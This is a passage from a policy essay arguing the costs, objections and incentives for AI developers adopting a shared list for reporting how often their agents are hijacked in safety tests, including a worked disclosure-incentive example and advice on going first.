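At an assumed $1 a run, the 80,000 runs in the full draft would cost $80,000 for each model. If each of the four safety documents that OpenAI published in eleven weeks had needed a full set, the total would have been $320,000. The largest companies could easily afford that, but a small developer might not be able to. Long tasks could cost far more than $1 each, and skilled human attackers would cost extra. Limiting the test to 10 attempts per scenario would cut the number of runs to 8,000. Developers also usually prepare model reports just before a release, when staff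 are busiest.

The security objection is weaker, because developers could follow the draft without publishing the text of attacks. The most serious objection is that honest reporting can reduce sales. A hurried buyer could easily prefer a developer that reports nothing to one that publishes a high hijacking rate, and if only one developer adopts the list, its rivals' sales staff can quote its results to buyers.

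Whether a developer benefits from withholding its hijacking rate depends on how buyers interpret silence. Suppose four developers have comparable rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and buyers assume that any silent developer has the average rate, about 19%. The developers with 5% and 10% gain by publishing. Buyers who notice that these two have published will realise that the other two must average 30%, so the developer with 20% now gains by publishing too. Only the developer with 40% is better off staying silent, and buyers can guess that its rate is high.

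This reasoning fails at present because the published rates aren't comparable and buyers can't tell whether a developer that publishes no rate has run the test. An agreed list would make the rates comparable, and requiring developers to either give a figure or state that they didn't test would solve much of the second problem. Buyers would also have to read the results, which many won't do unless someone puts them in a single table.

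Developers can also object that tests change faster than any reporting form. OpenAI retired its connector test within months of reporting the GPT-5.5 score, and its always-on agents don't fit neatly into the four surfaces that Anthropic reported. Trial leaders have the same concern about core outcome sets, and one asked Hughes and colleagues, "Who decides that a core outcome set I've developed is now obsolete?" The organisers of a hijacking list should name a body to maintain it and set a date for its first review before they publish it.

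### Who would gain from going first

A developer that already reports in detail has the least to lose from adopting an agreed list. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 already covered much of the draft list, so adopting it would have required less extra work from Anthropic than from OpenAI or Google. The list would also have made the gaps in rivals' reports visible, and readers would have been less likely to take the results of a thorough test as evidence of a weak model.

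Developers gain most from detailed reporting when their results are good, so a company that reports voluntarily may lose interest when a new model does worse. Developers could reduce this risk by committing to the list before they run their next tests. If two or three committed together, none would have to publish unflattering figures alone, and large buyers would have enough comparable results to start asking other developers for theirs.
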